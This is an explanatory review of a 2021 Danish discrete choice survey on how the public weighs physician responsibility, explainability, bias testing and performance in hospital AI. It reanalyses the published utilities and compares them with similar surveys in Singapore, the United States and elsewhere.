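# The 2021 Danish survey of public preferences on explainability and performance in medical AI

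## What the survey asked and how it was carried out

*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of what the Danish public wants from artificial intelligence (AI) in hospitals. The researchers asked 1,027 adults in Denmark to choose twelve times between AI systems that might diagnose them or suggest their treatment. The systems differed in six respects, including how well their decisions could be explained, how good those decisions were, and who was responsible for them. Respondents cared most that a physician stayed responsible. Explainability ranked second and performance fourth.

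### The assumed conflict

Much of the AI that reads medical images is deep learning software, which has a very large number of adjustable values. Developers tune these values on labelled examples until the software's answers match the labels. They don't write a rule for telling a melanoma from a harmless mole. A dermatologist can point to an irregular border, but a deep learning model reaches its answer through a long calculation in which no single value has to correspond to anything a doctor would call a reason. Ploug and colleagues describe this opacity by saying that people cannot fully spell out many aspects of the procedure and cannot retrace the exact reasoning step by step in real time. A program that adds up points for age, blood pressure and smoking has neither problem, but it may miss patterns that the larger model picks up.

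Ploug and colleagues assume that the trade-off between explainability and performance in medical AI is "a real dilemma". They base this assumption on earlier literature, in which the better-performing models seem to be the most opaque, and do not test it themselves. They also limit it to the present, since a fully explainable system that outperforms today's models is conceptually possible and may yet be invented. Until then, they argue, someone has to balance the two, and the public's preferences should count in that decision.

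European data protection law doesn't settle how to balance explainability against performance. When a computer system profiles people, the law gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". On a minimal reading, a hospital satisfies this by telling a patient that an automated system contributed to the decision. On a maximal reading, the patient would have access to every step, which some of the best systems could not provide.

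Two of the four authors work in applied ethics. Thomas Ploug, of the Department of Communication and Psychology at Aalborg University in Copenhagen, writes on informed consent, explainable AI and the right to contest AI decisions, according to the university. Søren Holm, of the Centre for Social Ethics and Policy in Manchester, has degrees in medicine and in philosophy and religious studies, according to the University of Manchester. Both are former members of Denmark's national ethics council. Anna Sundby, from Ploug's department, had already surveyed 2,637 people online about genome sequencing in psychiatric research for her doctorate, described in Aarhus University's *Potentielle interessenter i psykiatrisk genomforsknings stemme* (2018). Thomas Moeslund researches computer vision at Aalborg's Visual Analysis and Perception Lab. The four declared no conflicts of interest.

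### Why choices and not ratings

People asked how important each feature of an AI system is tend to call every feature important. In *Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts*, Holm and Ploug (2023) asked 643 Danes to rate features this way, on a scale from 1 (complete agreement that a feature mattered) to 5 (complete disagreement). For medical diagnosis, all five features averaged between 1.36 and 1.61. A hospital that cannot have all five learns little from these ratings about which to give up.

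In a choice-based conjoint survey, which health economists call a discrete choice experiment, people choose between described options. For example, a traveller might choose between a 100-kroner train ticket that involves a change and a 200-kroner ticket for a direct train. A traveller who picks the direct train values avoiding the change at more than 100 kroner, whatever they might say about the importance of price. Price and connection are the *attributes*, and 100 kroner and 200 kroner are the two *levels* of price.

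After the traveller has made several such choices between varied tickets, an analyst finds the set of numbers, one per level, that best predicts those choices. These numbers are called *part-worth utilities*, and only the differences between levels of the same attribute are meaningful. Suppose they are +1 for a direct train, −1 for a change, +0.5 for the low price and −0.5 for the high one. The expensive direct train then totals 0.5 and the cheap one with a change totals −0.5. The usual model calculates the probability of choosing an option by raising *e* to the power of its total and dividing by the sum of these values for all the options on offer. This gives the direct train a probability of about 73%.

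Researchers still use conjoint surveys to study medical AI. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* reports one of 3,000 people in the United States, carried out in December 2024 and January 2025. The researchers registered their plan in advance. Ploug and colleagues mention no such registration.

### From two focus groups to six attributes

A conjoint survey can only compare the attributes its designers include, so the researchers first had to find out which ones people care about. In September 2019 they held two focus groups of five or six people each, aged 27 to 75, from the consumer panel of the polling company Kantar Gallup. Each group talked for about two hours. After a short introduction to AI, the participants discussed two scenarios in which AI made health care decisions. The researchers asked them, for instance, how important it is to explain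 how AI reaches its decisions, even if this makes them less accurate.

The researchers chose six attributes based on these conversations and the literature. The conversations involved only ten to twelve people. The researchers had also raised explanation and accuracy themselves, so including those two attributes doesn't show that the public would have mentioned them unprompted.

| Attribute | What it describes | Levels |
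|---|---|---|
| Type | What the AI is used for | Diagnostics; treatment planning |
| Explanation | How well the AI's decision can be explained | Equally explainable as physician's decision; not as explainable as physician's decision; no explanation available |
| Performance | How good the AI's decision is | Significantly better than physician's; somewhat better than physician's; equally good as physician's |
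| Responsibility | Who is responsible for the decision | Physician; AI system |
| Discrimination | Whether anyone has tested the system for biased decisions | Tested; not tested |
| Severity | Which illnesses the AI is used for | Only less severe disease; both less severe and very severe disease |

The performance levels start at "equally good" because the researchers assumed that hospitals would only introduce a system known to match a trained professional. This choice is directly relevant to the low weight that performance received. The researchers also measured explanation against a physician's, without stating what a physician's explanation contains. The survey did not include cost, waiting time or privacy.

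### A choice task

Two attributes had three levels and four had two, giving 144 possible AI systems and nearly half a million possible sets of three. Each person could compare only a small fraction of these sets, so the researchers used software to generate 100 versions of the questionnaire, each with 12 tasks, and gave each version to roughly ten people. Every task offered three systems and a "None of these" option, though the paper does not report how often anyone chose that option.

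The software followed three rules. Levels should repeat as little as possible within a task, so that the options really differ. Each respondent should see the levels of an attribute about equally often. And the levels of different attributes should vary independently, so that the analyst can tell their effects apart. A task put together from the published levels under these rules looks like this:

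| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Diagnostics | Treatment planning | Diagnostics |
| Explanation | No explanation available | Equally explainable as physician's decision | Not as explainable as physician's decision |
| Performance | Significantly better than physician's | Equally good as physician's | Somewhat better than physician's |
| Responsibility | Physician | AI system | Physician |
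| Discrimination | Tested for biased decisions | Not tested for biased decisions | Not tested for biased decisions |
| Severity | Only less severe disease | Less severe and very severe disease | Less severe and very severe disease |
| **Your choice** | ☐ | ☐ | ☐ |

☐ None of these

Someone who most wants an explanation will pick B, even though that system has not been tested for bias and is itself responsible for the decision. Someone who picks A might do so for its performance, the physician's responsibility or the bias test. Since A and B differ on every line, one answer is not enough to separate these motives. The survey could separate them because it collected twelve answers from each of a thousand people and reshuffled the levels each time.

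Because of the independence rule, the survey did not build in the trade-off between explainability and performance that motivated it. In roughly one task in three, the best-explained system would also have been the best-performing one. The researchers inferred the relative weight of explanation and performance from all the choices together, and never told respondents that more of one meant less of the other.

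### Who answered, and when

The researchers drew 1,678 people from Kantar Gallup's panel of 53,000 active members, in proportions meant to match the adult population of Denmark. They emailed invitations, then sent up to three email reminders and three text messages over the next 31 days. Of those invited, 1,441 opened the questionnaire and 1,027 finished it, for a reported response rate of 61.2%. The respondents' average age was 50, and slightly more than half were men. Over a third had a chronic illness, and four in five had seen their general practitioner in the past year.

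Ploug and colleagues reasonably call the 61.2% response rate good for a population survey. They compared the sample with its targets for gender, age, region and education, found a match of 88%, and conclude that the findings probably reflect the views of Danes at large. There are two reasons for a little more caution. First, everyone invited had already joined a survey panel, and a match on four background variables cannot show that panel members think about technology as other Danes do. Second, 414 people, 29% of those who opened the questionnaire, quit before the end and were left out of the analysis. The paper does not describe how they differed from those who finished. If they found the tasks confusing or had no interest in AI, the remaining sample is more engaged than Danes in general.

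Ploug and colleagues do not report when they carried out the survey, but it must have been between the focus groups of September 2019 and 18 December 2020, when they submitted the manuscript. People may therefore have answered before or during the Covid-19 pandemic. They answered about two years or more before the release of ChatGPT, and the results describe a public that had hardly ever knowingly used such systems.

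### From choices to part-worth utilities

Kantar Gallup estimated the part-worth utilities using hierarchical Bayes. Twelve choices are very few for working out one person's weights for six attributes, so the method treats each respondent as a member of a population whose preferences cluster around an average with a certain spread. The software starts from a rough guess and then alternates between two steps. It adjusts each person's values using that person's choices and the population pattern, and then adjusts the population pattern using everyone's values. Kantar Gallup discarded the first 190,000 rounds, because early rounds still depend on the starting guess, and then kept 10,000 draws for each respondent.

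This makes the averages for the whole sample fairly reliable. Estimates for individuals are less reliable, because the method moves them toward the overall average when a person gave few or erratic answers. This can also shrink differences between groups, such as the young and the old, unless the analyst includes the groups in the model, and the paper does not mention this step.

### Hypothetical choices and a pointed introduction

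None of the respondents was ill and waiting for one of these systems to decide, and Danish hospitals did not yet use AI to the extent the scenarios implied. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They reply that asking people about hypothetical situations is part of the method, that most respondents know the clinical setting from their own experience, and that for setting general policy it is better to know what people prefer when they are not in distress. The last argument has some force, since laws and hospital rules are made in advance, but it applies only to distress. Respondents also had nothing at stake, because passing up a better diagnosis in a survey does them no harm. Nor does visiting a doctor give them experience of choosing between AI systems.

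Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025) list this hypothetical bias among the method's limits in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, which adapted the questionnaire for Singapore and had Ploug and Holm as co-authors. They add that people may simplify when trade-offs get hard. With eighteen descriptions on each of twelve pages, some respondents may well have looked for one or two favourite lines and skipped the rest.

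The Danish respondents probably also knew little about AI. Ploug and colleagues expected this, and suggest that the answers partly reflect attitudes to any new technology in health care. They argue that governments must still make policy now and should revise it as views change. In Holm and Ploug's later survey, which Kantar ran in December 2021, 393 of the 643 respondents said they knew "nothing" or "a little" about AI, which supports the expectation.

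The survey's introduction mattered more than usual because it may have been most of the information many respondents had. It began favourably, describing how developers train AI on pictures of eyes or moles and calling the systems "quite good" at diagnosis and treatment suggestions. Respondents then read that the systems "sometimes make errors or differentiate unjustly between patients", and that their suggestions can be difficult to explain, immediately before being asked to set priorities. Ploug and colleagues defend the passage as true. They say that there is no standard for a neutral description, that supporters and critics of AI would each have wanted different additions, and that the risk of bias is low, though they cannot rule it out.

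Even a true warning about unexplained and unjust decisions can push people toward explained and tested systems if they read it just before choosing between explained and unexplained, tested and untested ones. The passage is less likely to account for the top result, because it does not mention responsibility. Holm and Ploug's later survey offers a rough check, since its introduction named no faults of AI. For medical diagnosis, its respondents rated human responsibility most important, followed by explanation, freedom from discrimination and performance, the same order as in 2021. The last three averages are within a tenth of a point of each other, so this is only weak evidence that the warning did not produce the 2021 order.

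## What the respondents preferred and how to read the figures

Responsibility for the decision accounted for almost half of the total weight in respondents' choices. Explanation accounted for just over a quarter, testing for discrimination about a seventh, and performance 6.6%. The table gives the part-worth utilities and importance percentages that Ploug and colleagues published. Its last column shows the percentages recalculated from the same utilities by the method most researchers use.

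| Attribute | Part-worth utility of each level | Published importance | Best-to-worst importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Physician +1.900; AI system −1.900 | 46.8% | 48.1% |
| Explanation | Equally explainable as physician's decision +1.106; not as explainable −0.270; no explanation −0.836 | 27.3% | 24.6% |
| Discrimination | Tested +0.602; not tested −0.602 | 14.8% | 15.2% |
| Performance | Significantly better than physician's +0.267; somewhat better +0.052; equally good −0.319 | 6.6% | 7.4% |
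| Type | Diagnostics +0.123; treatment planning −0.123 | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Severity | Only less severe disease +0.060; both less severe and very severe disease −0.060 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The utilities of each attribute add up to zero, so some have to be negative even if respondents liked every level. *Interpreting Conjoint Analysis Data*, a guide from Sawtooth Software, whose programs Kantar Gallup used, gives the example of a car that does 30 miles to the gallon. Its utility is negative if the other cars do 40 and 50, even if every respondent would be happy with 30. Similarly, "equally good as physician's" has a utility of −0.319 only because both alternatives were better.

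### Where the percentages come from

An attribute's relative importance is its share of the total weight, normally calculated as the gap between its best and worst levels divided by the sum of the gaps for all the attributes. For responsibility, the gap is 3.800 and the six gaps add up to 7.898, so its relative importance is 48.1%.

Ploug and colleagues published a figure of 46.8% for responsibility without explaining how they calculated it. They appear to have divided each attribute's highest utility in their table by the sum of all six attributes' highest utilities, since this reproduces all six published percentages exactly. For responsibility, 1.900 divided by 4.058 is 46.8%.

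For attributes with two levels the shortcut does little harm, since the highest utility is always half the gap. With three levels, the highest utility can be more or less than half the gap. It is 57% for explanation and 46% for performance, so explanation is about 4.1 times as important as performance in the published figures, but 3.3 times by the usual method. Both methods rank the six attributes in the same order. Gonzalez (2019), in *A Guide to Measuring and Interpreting Attribute Importance*, asks researchers to report how they calculate importance because the choice of method can change both the values and their meaning.

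The 46.8% figure describes how much of the difference between the most and least attractive systems in the survey came from responsibility. The paper doesn't report what proportion of Danes put responsibility first. The percentage also depends on which other attributes and levels the researchers included. For instance, the lowest performance level was already as good as a physician. This is why *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a 2026 review of 27 such studies by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, used importance to describe preferences within each study but did not compare its size between studies.

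### What people would give up

The utilities are more useful than the percentages for estimating the trade-offs respondents would make. For example, suppose one AI system explains its decisions and performs as well as a physician, while another gives no explanation but performs significantly better. If the systems are otherwise identical, the first system's utility is 1.942 higher for explanation and 0.586 lower for performance, so its total utility is 1.356 higher.

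As in the train ticket example, the logit rule turns this lead into a probability. With two options, only the difference between the totals matters. Since *e* to the power of 1.356 is about 3.9, the odds are 3.9 to 1 in favour of the explained system. That is a split of roughly 80% to 20%, the survey's clearest result on the question that prompted it.

The preference disappears if the explanation was already worse than a physician's. Going from "not as explainable" to no explanation at all lowers utility by 0.566, while going from equal to significantly better performance raises it by 0.586. These changes nearly cancel, so the unexplained, better-performing system gets a 50.5% share under the logit rule.

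Most of the value respondents placed on explanation therefore came from the step between a partial explanation and one as good as a doctor's, which accounted for 1.376 of the 1.942, or 71%. They did not value a partial explanation much more than none. "The public prefers explainability to performance" is too broad a summary, because respondents preferred an explanation as good as a doctor's to better performance, but were about evenly split between better performance and an explanation that fell short of a doctor's.

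Improving performance from equally good to somewhat better was worth 0.371, and improving it from somewhat to significantly better was worth only another 0.215. The survey gave no error rates, so respondents had to decide for themselves how many missed tumours separated "somewhat" from "significantly". Ploug and colleagues considered using percentages, but thought that people might find them hard to understand and that they would suggest more precision than hospitals could deliver in routine use.

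Responsibility mattered more to respondents than explanation, performance and discrimination testing combined. Moving responsibility from the AI system to a physician was worth 3.800, while going from the worst to the best level on the other three was worth 3.732 in total. Respondents would therefore have slightly preferred a system that was unexplained, not tested for discrimination and no better than a physician over one that was explained, tested and significantly better, if a physician was responsible for the first and the AI for the second.

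The same addition gives a total utility for each system in the choice task shown earlier. System A has no explanation, but it was tested, performs significantly better and leaves responsibility with a physician, and it totals 2.116. System C totals 1.143. System B has the best explanation, but it was untested and is itself responsible, and it totals −1.898. Excluding "None of these", for which the paper gives no utility, the logit rule predicts that 72% would choose A, 27% C and 1% B.

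All these sums assume that the value of one feature doesn't depend on the others, which may be wrong. When a physician is responsible, patients might care less about an explanation from the AI because they can ask the physician about the decision, or they might care more because they expect the physician to understand the decision. The published utilities don't show which, if either, is true.

### Averages and individuals

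A predicted share of 80% only approximates how many people would choose the explained system, because it is calculated from average utilities. Orme (2019), in *Market Simulators for Conjoint Analysis*, uses an example of three imaginary people choosing a colour to show how badly averages can mislead. Red has the highest average utility, but two of the people like blue best and the third likes yellow best, so nobody would choose red.

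Disagreement among the Danes could affect the 80% in a similar way. Suppose half of them favoured the explained system by 3.000 and the other half favoured the better-performing one by 0.288. The average lead would still be 1.356, but applying the logit rule to each half and averaging the results gives the explained system 69%. The paper doesn't report how much individuals differed, so the true share's distance from 80% is unknown.

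According to Sawtooth Software, leading researchers tend to find that people choose more consistently in questionnaires than in real life. Analysts who correct for this often multiply the utilities by between 0.3 and 0.8. With a multiplier of 0.5, the 80% becomes 66%. The direction of the preference stays the same, but planning a hospital service around the exact figure would be unwise.

The paper reports no standard errors either, so readers can't tell how precisely the survey measured each utility. This matters most where the totals are close. The leads of 0.020 for better performance over a partial explanation and 0.068 for responsibility over the other three attributes combined are best treated as ties. Sampling error is much less likely to have produced the lead of 1.356. For a rough comparison, Toh and colleagues reported a 95% confidence interval three percentage points wide for the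 importance of responsibility among 517 of their respondents in Singapore. The Danish survey had 1,027 respondents, so its interval would probably be narrower, unless Danes disagreed with each other much more.

### What "responsible" meant

The survey's strongest result depends on the word "responsible", which the survey did not define. Respondents saw "Physician responsible for decision" or "System responsible for decision" and had to work out for themselves what being responsible involved.

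If an AI system misses a tumour on a chest X-ray, one respondent may want a radiologist to have looked at the image and been able to overrule the software. Another may want somebody to answer the complaint and pay compensation. A third may just want a human to deliver the diagnosis and talk about it. A hospital could provide any of these without the others. For example, it could make radiologists liable for hundreds of AI readings a day that they have no time to check, which would satisfy the second respondent but not the first.

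Ploug and colleagues mostly write that physicians have "final" or "ultimate" responsibility, which could mean either having the final say or being liable. The Singapore questionnaire was a little more specific and described the attribute as who "ultimately bears responsibility" for the AI system's suggestions. That sounds more like liability, yet Toh and colleagues interpret the result as support for human oversight, which is closer to having the final say. Neither paper reports asking respondents how they understood "responsibility".

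The alternative was also strange, because nobody can sue software or take away its medical licence. Some respondents may therefore have read "system responsible" as "nobody responsible". If so, part of the 3.800 measures how much they disliked having no one to hold to account, and an option such as "hospital responsible" or "manufacturer responsible" might have done much better than "system responsible".

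Respondents may also have assumed that a responsible physician would check the AI's decision and explain it to them. In that case, some of the weight they gave to responsibility reflects how much they valued performance and explanation. The survey establishes that Danes strongly preferred systems that listed a physician as responsible, but not which duties a hospital should give that physician.

### Trust, fear and hope

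Besides the choice tasks, respondents answered eleven questions about trust in health care and technology and about their expectations of AI. In the table, "some or a lot" combines the two highest answers and "little or less" combines the three lowest.

| Statement | Some or a lot | Little or less | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in physicians | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Trust in the health care system | 84% | 14% | 2% |
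| Trust in technology | 81% | 16% | 3% |
| AI will lead to more data collection and mass surveillance | 72% | 15% | 12% |
| AI will lead to loss of control to machines | 37% | 49% | 14% |
| AI will lead to unemployment | 26% | 57% | 17% |
| AI will cause unintentional harm to humans | 24% | 55% | 21% |
| AI will lead to longer lives | 37% | 41% | 22% |
| AI will lead to more quality of life | 35% | 47% | 18% |
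| AI will lead to more jobs | 21% | 58% | 20% |
| AI will lead to peace and political stability | 8% | 65% | 27% |

Ploug and colleagues summarise these answers as showing that respondents generally trusted health care and technology, did not particularly fear AI, and generally believed it would have positive implications for society. The figures support the claim about trust. They support the claim about fear for unemployment and unintentional harm, but not for surveillance, which almost three-quarters of respondents expected to some degree or a lot.

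The third part of the summary is hard to defend. On all four hopeful statements, more people answered "little" or less than "some" or more. Even for longer lives, the most popular of the four, only 37% answered "some" or more. The summary is accurate only if "little" and "very little" count as expecting good from AI. The translation may have changed the meaning, since "a little" would be more hopeful than "little". Even then, respondents were far more confident that AI would increase surveillance than that it would improve lives.

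The survey had no question about whether respondents trusted medical AI. Trust in technology isn't a good substitute, because someone can trust a phone or a pacemaker and still not want software to diagnose them.

Ploug and colleagues found no significant relationship between respondents' trust and the weight they gave to responsibility. The data therefore don't support the idea that respondents valued responsibility because they trust physicians, as 89% of them do. However, the trust scale was a poor test of this idea because it combined trust in physicians, the health system and technology into one score, and people who trust technology might be more willing to leave responsibility to a machine.

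### Differences between groups

Ploug and colleagues compared the weight of each attribute across ten characteristics of the respondents, including gender, age, education, recent contact with health care, and scores for trust, fear and hope. They used a stricter significance threshold than usual because they made so many comparisons. Of the 60 combinations of attribute and characteristic, 14 were significant, and half of those concerned performance.

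Most of the differences were small. Women gave discrimination testing a weight of 0.682 and men 0.542. Responsibility mattered slightly more in the most rural areas (1.940) than in the most urban ones (1.792). The weight of explanation did not differ significantly on any of the ten characteristics, and people with a chronic illness or a recent hospital stay did not differ significantly from others on any attribute. Ploug and colleagues take this last finding as a sign that patients and non-patients want broadly the same things from AI. That is reasonable for the illnesses people commonly live with, but people facing a serious diagnosis were not a separate group in the survey.

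People who trusted health care and technology more gave performance slightly more weight, with a correlation of 0.093 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with hope about AI was 0.243, the strongest in the study, but it accounts for only about 6% of the variation between people. People who feared AI more also gave performance more weight (0.170). Perhaps people with definite views about AI, hopeful or fearful, had thought more about how well it works. Hierarchical Bayes estimation may have weakened these correlations somewhat.

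Education is the exception, as performance had a weight of 0.179 among the least educated respondents and 0.659, nearly four times as much, among the most educated. These weights have a different basis from the importance percentages. Their reported average is 0.319, the size of the utility for "equally good" performance, while the published 6.6% is based on 0.267. The weights therefore seem to measure how much people minded a system that was only as good as a physician.

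The ranking of the attributes may be slightly different for the most educated respondents, although Ploug and colleagues write that group differences do not fundamentally change it. If the most educated respondents' preferences followed the same pattern across the three performance levels as everyone else's, the gap between the best and worst levels would be about 1.21. The average gap for discrimination testing was 1.204, and it did not differ significantly by education. Performance would then be tied with discrimination testing for third place, still well behind explanation.

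The paper doesn't define the education groups in this comparison. Elsewhere it divides respondents into three, with 37% in the group that had been to university or university college. If that were the "highest" group here, the middle group would need a performance weight of about 0.09, lower than in either of the other groups, to produce the overall average. "Highest" more likely refers to a smaller group, perhaps people with long university degrees. The figure of 0.659 would then come from fewer people and be less certain.

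The least educated respondents preferred hospitals to use AI only for less severe disease (0.122), while the most educated preferred them to use it for very severe disease as well (−0.226). These opposing preferences partly cancel when averaged, so severity's overall importance of 1.5% understates how much it mattered to some respondents.

Sawtooth Software warns about this problem. If half of a sample prefers Coke and the other half Pepsi, the average utilities are equal and brand appears not to matter. Sawtooth advises calculating importance for each person and then averaging. Ploug and colleagues apparently did not do this, although Kantar Gallup had estimates for every respondent. The published Danish percentages can be reproduced from the average utilities alone. Toh and colleagues calculated importance person by person in Singapore, and the importance of severity came to roughly 11%.

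The person-by-person method is also biased. The gap between best and worst can't be negative, so random error in people's answers makes unimportant attributes look more important than they are. The true figure for severity in Denmark is probably higher than 1.5%, but how much higher can't be calculated from the published data. The result for responsibility is less doubtful, because it came first even though any opposite preferences would have made its average smaller.

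## How far the ranking depends on the design

Performance ranked fourth in a survey where every system was at least as good as a physician. An attribute's measured importance depends on the gap between its best and worst levels, so narrowing the gap lowers the importance. A traveller choosing between train fares of 100 and 200 kroner will consider the price. If the fares are 100 and 105 kroner, the same traveller will nearly always choose based on the connection, and an analyst may conclude that price hardly matters.

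### No system worse than a physician

The survey's highest level of explanation matched a physician's, as did its lowest level of performance. Respondents were therefore weighing losing some of the explanation they expect from doctors against gaining better performance than doctors can provide. People often mind a loss more than they welcome a gain of similar size.

The published utilities give a rough idea of how including worse systems would have changed the ranking. The gap was 0.586 for performance and 1.942 for explanation, so the two gaps would have been equal if the worst system had a utility 1.356 below "equally good". The steps between performance levels grew from 0.215 between the top two to 0.371 between the bottom two, a factor of about 1.7. If two further steps, to "somewhat worse" and "significantly worse", had grown at the same rate, the gap for performance would have been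 about 2.33. That would have put performance second, ahead of explanation but still well behind responsibility at 3.800. Two steps are little to extrapolate from, but explanation's lead over performance could easily depend on how poor the worst performance level was.

Ploug and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the limited role of performance "arguably reflects the chosen levels" and that including worse systems would probably have changed its weight. They defend the chosen levels as the most likely future for hospitals, since health care professionals would resist a system that performed significantly worse than physicians, and such a system could face a legal challenge in some countries. They claim that once AI is at least as good as a physician, the public has little interest in further improvement if it means giving up other things they value. The data support that claim much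 better than they support the unconditional ranking in the paper's abstract, which doesn't mention the lowest performance level.

The defence works for a hospital that can keep using its physicians. It works less well where physicians are scarce, because a patient might reasonably prefer a slightly worse system to a long wait. Medical AI also performs differently across care environments, so a system that matched physicians in testing may not match them everywhere. And if full explainability is only available from a system that performs worse than a physician, the survey has no data on whether people would accept that system.

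### The same questions in Singapore

Toh and colleagues gave the adapted questionnaire to members of a health opinion panel in Singapore between August and October 2023. It was completed by 596 people, 47% of those invited. ChatGPT had been released by then, so the respondents had probably heard far more about AI than the Danes had. The attributes were the same, and the lowest performance level was again "as good as a doctor's". The Singapore survey can therefore test whether the ranking holds in another country, but not whether it would hold with a wider range of performance levels.

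In Singapore, the top three attributes came in the same order as in Denmark. Responsibility had an importance of 31.5%, explainability 27.7% and discrimination testing 15.9%. Performance, called quality in the Singapore survey, had about 9%. Toh and colleagues list it fourth, as in Denmark, but it ranks fifth in their subgroup figures, behind severity at about 11%. Severity was ahead of performance in every subgroup they report except the 15 people of "other" ethnicity.

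Responsibility's published weight was 46.8% in Denmark, compared with 31.5% in Singapore, but this difference doesn't show that Singaporeans care less about responsibility. The Singapore percentages appear to be averages of each respondent's own, so opposed preferences don't cancel as they do in the Danish percentages. Suppose two people both prefer a responsible doctor by 3 points of utility, but one prefers AI only for minor illness by 1 point and the other prefers the reverse by 1 point. The Danish method gives responsibility 100% of the weight, and the Singapore method gives it 75%. The two countries' figures could therefore differ substantially even if their residents had identical preferences.

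Toh and colleagues also write that their respondents had a stronger preference for explainability than for the doctor's responsibility. This is doubtful, because it compares single part-worth utilities from different attributes. "Can be explained like a doctor's" had the highest utility of any level, but explainability has three levels and responsibility two, and the utilities within each attribute add up to zero. If responsibility had utilities of +1.9 and −1.9, and explainability had +2.4, −1.2 and −1.2, explainability would have the higher top value, but moving from its worst to its best level would add only 3.6, compared with 3.8 for responsibility. The importance percentages in the Singapore paper avoid this problem, and responsibility ranks first on them.

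The most educated Danes gave performance nearly four times as much weight as the least educated, but this difference did not reappear in Singapore, where people with and without a bachelor's degree gave quality almost the same importance (9.0% and 9.4%). Graduates there gave responsibility more importance than non-graduates did (33.1% compared with 29.6%).

### Asking about the lowest level itself

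The rating survey by Holm and Ploug produced the same order for medical diagnosis, but with nearly equal scores. On a scale where 1 is the top rating, human responsibility averaged 1.36, explanation 1.49, knowing that the system does not discriminate 1.53, and performance 1.57. More than half of the respondents gave each feature the top rating, which leaves little room for the averages to differ.

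The wording of the performance item is more informative than its rank. Respondents rated how important it was that the system "performs at least as well as a human decision-maker". Every system in the conjoint survey met that standard, so nobody had to give anything up for it. When Holm and Ploug asked about it directly, Danes considered it almost as important as an explanation. For ambulance dispatch, where a wrong decision can be fatal within minutes, they rated it as more important than an explanation (1.63 against 1.73, where a lower score means more important).

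### What happens when AI can be worse than a doctor

*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, a US survey of 3,000 adults by Bracic and colleagues, is the best test of a wider performance range. Respondents imagined visiting a medical facility where AI diagnoses a rash from a photograph. Each made six choices, each between two such visits. The AI's performance ranged from worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist. The visits also varied in whether a clinician was present, what data developers had trained the AI on, and whether the US Food and Drug Administration, the Mayo Clinic or the local hospital had approved it.

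The researchers measured how much each level of an attribute raised the chance that someone would pick a visit, averaged over the other attributes. Performance had the largest effect. Replacing an AI worse than a general practitioner with one better than a specialist raised the chance by 32.5 percentage points, while adding a clinician raised it by 18.4 points. Respondents also explained their first choice in their own words, and more of them mentioned performance (26%) than the clinician (23%).

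However, 19.1 of the 32.5 points came from the bottom step, between an AI worse than a general practitioner and one about as good. The table shows what the ranking would have been if the researchers had left out the lower levels and the other effects had stayed the same.

| Lowest performance level | Gain from there to "better than a specialist" | Place among the six attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than a general practitioner (the actual survey) | 32.5 points | First |
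| About the same as a general practitioner | 13.4 points | Second, behind a clinician's presence |
| About the same as a specialist | 7.7 points | Last, practically level with local hospital certification |

The Danish survey's lowest level, "equally good as physician's", corresponds to the second or third row, depending on which physician respondents had in mind. The American results therefore fit the Danish ones, with people in both countries caring more about a doctor's involvement than about AI performing better than a doctor. Americans also cared a great deal about AI being no worse than a doctor, which the Danish survey could not detect.

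That study did not include explainability among its attributes, so it can't show whether explanation would still outrank performance over the wider range. It also covered a clinician's presence, which is different from a physician's responsibility, and a rash, which is less frightening than many of the illnesses a Danish respondent could have imagined.

### Explanation against accuracy

Other researchers have asked people directly to choose between explanation and accuracy, and their results seem to contradict each other.

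For *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. One question offered a diagnostic system with "a high degree of accuracy" and a clearly comprehensible decision path, and another with "a higher accuracy" but an incomprehensible path. The first system got 70.2% of the answers overall and 67.6% in Europe. The sample was not random, because hospital staff handed out the questionnaires or displayed them in waiting rooms, but the majority is large and appears on every continent.

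van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report nearly the opposite from two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. In each, 18 members of the public spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing AI, and then voted on which of three systems an organisation should use. System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than human experts. System B matched the experts and gave a partial explanation, and system C was more accurate than they were and gave none. For diagnosing strokes, 31 of the 36 jurors chose C, five chose B and nobody chose A. For matching donated kidneys to patients, 33 chose C. The jurors were not simply enthusiastic about automation. Before the juries began, 23 of them had said they were not very or not at all comfortable with fully automated decisions, and in a criminal justice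 scenario only eight chose C.

In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022), people set a slider between a completely accurate AI that was not at all explainable and a completely explainable AI that was not at all accurate. The average position was on the accurate side of the midpoint, at −0.36 among 112 Americans and −0.32 among a further 1,344. The reported statistics imply that this is only about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how far answers spread around their average. That is a modest preference for accuracy, considering that an explainable AI with no accuracy would be useless. The averages also cover five uses of AI, including hiring and allocating standby seats on flights. The only medical use was allocating vaccines, so the study provides little evidence about diagnosis.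 Nussberger and colleagues add that their definition of accuracy emphasised mistakes, which may have made accuracy more attractive.

The results of these studies differ much less when the options are compared directly. For the Danish survey, the table uses shares predicted from the survey's average utilities.

| Study | System with the better explanation | System without an explanation | Preference |
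|---|---|---|---|
| Ploug and colleagues | As good as a physician, explained as well as a physician's decision | Significantly better than a physician | About 80% for the explained system |
| Ploug and colleagues | As good as a physician, explained less well than a physician's decision | Significantly better than a physician | About even |
| Busch and colleagues | High accuracy, comprehensible | Higher accuracy | 70% for the explained system |
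| van der Veer and colleagues, stroke | As good as human experts, partly explained (or worse, fully explained) | Better than human experts | 86% for the unexplained system |
| Nussberger and colleagues | Not at all accurate, completely explainable | Completely accurate | Modest lean towards accuracy |

People favoured the explained system when it offered a full explanation and still performed well. The British jurors did not have that option, because full explanation always came with below-expert accuracy. They therefore could not express the preference that the Danes and the hospital patients expressed most clearly.

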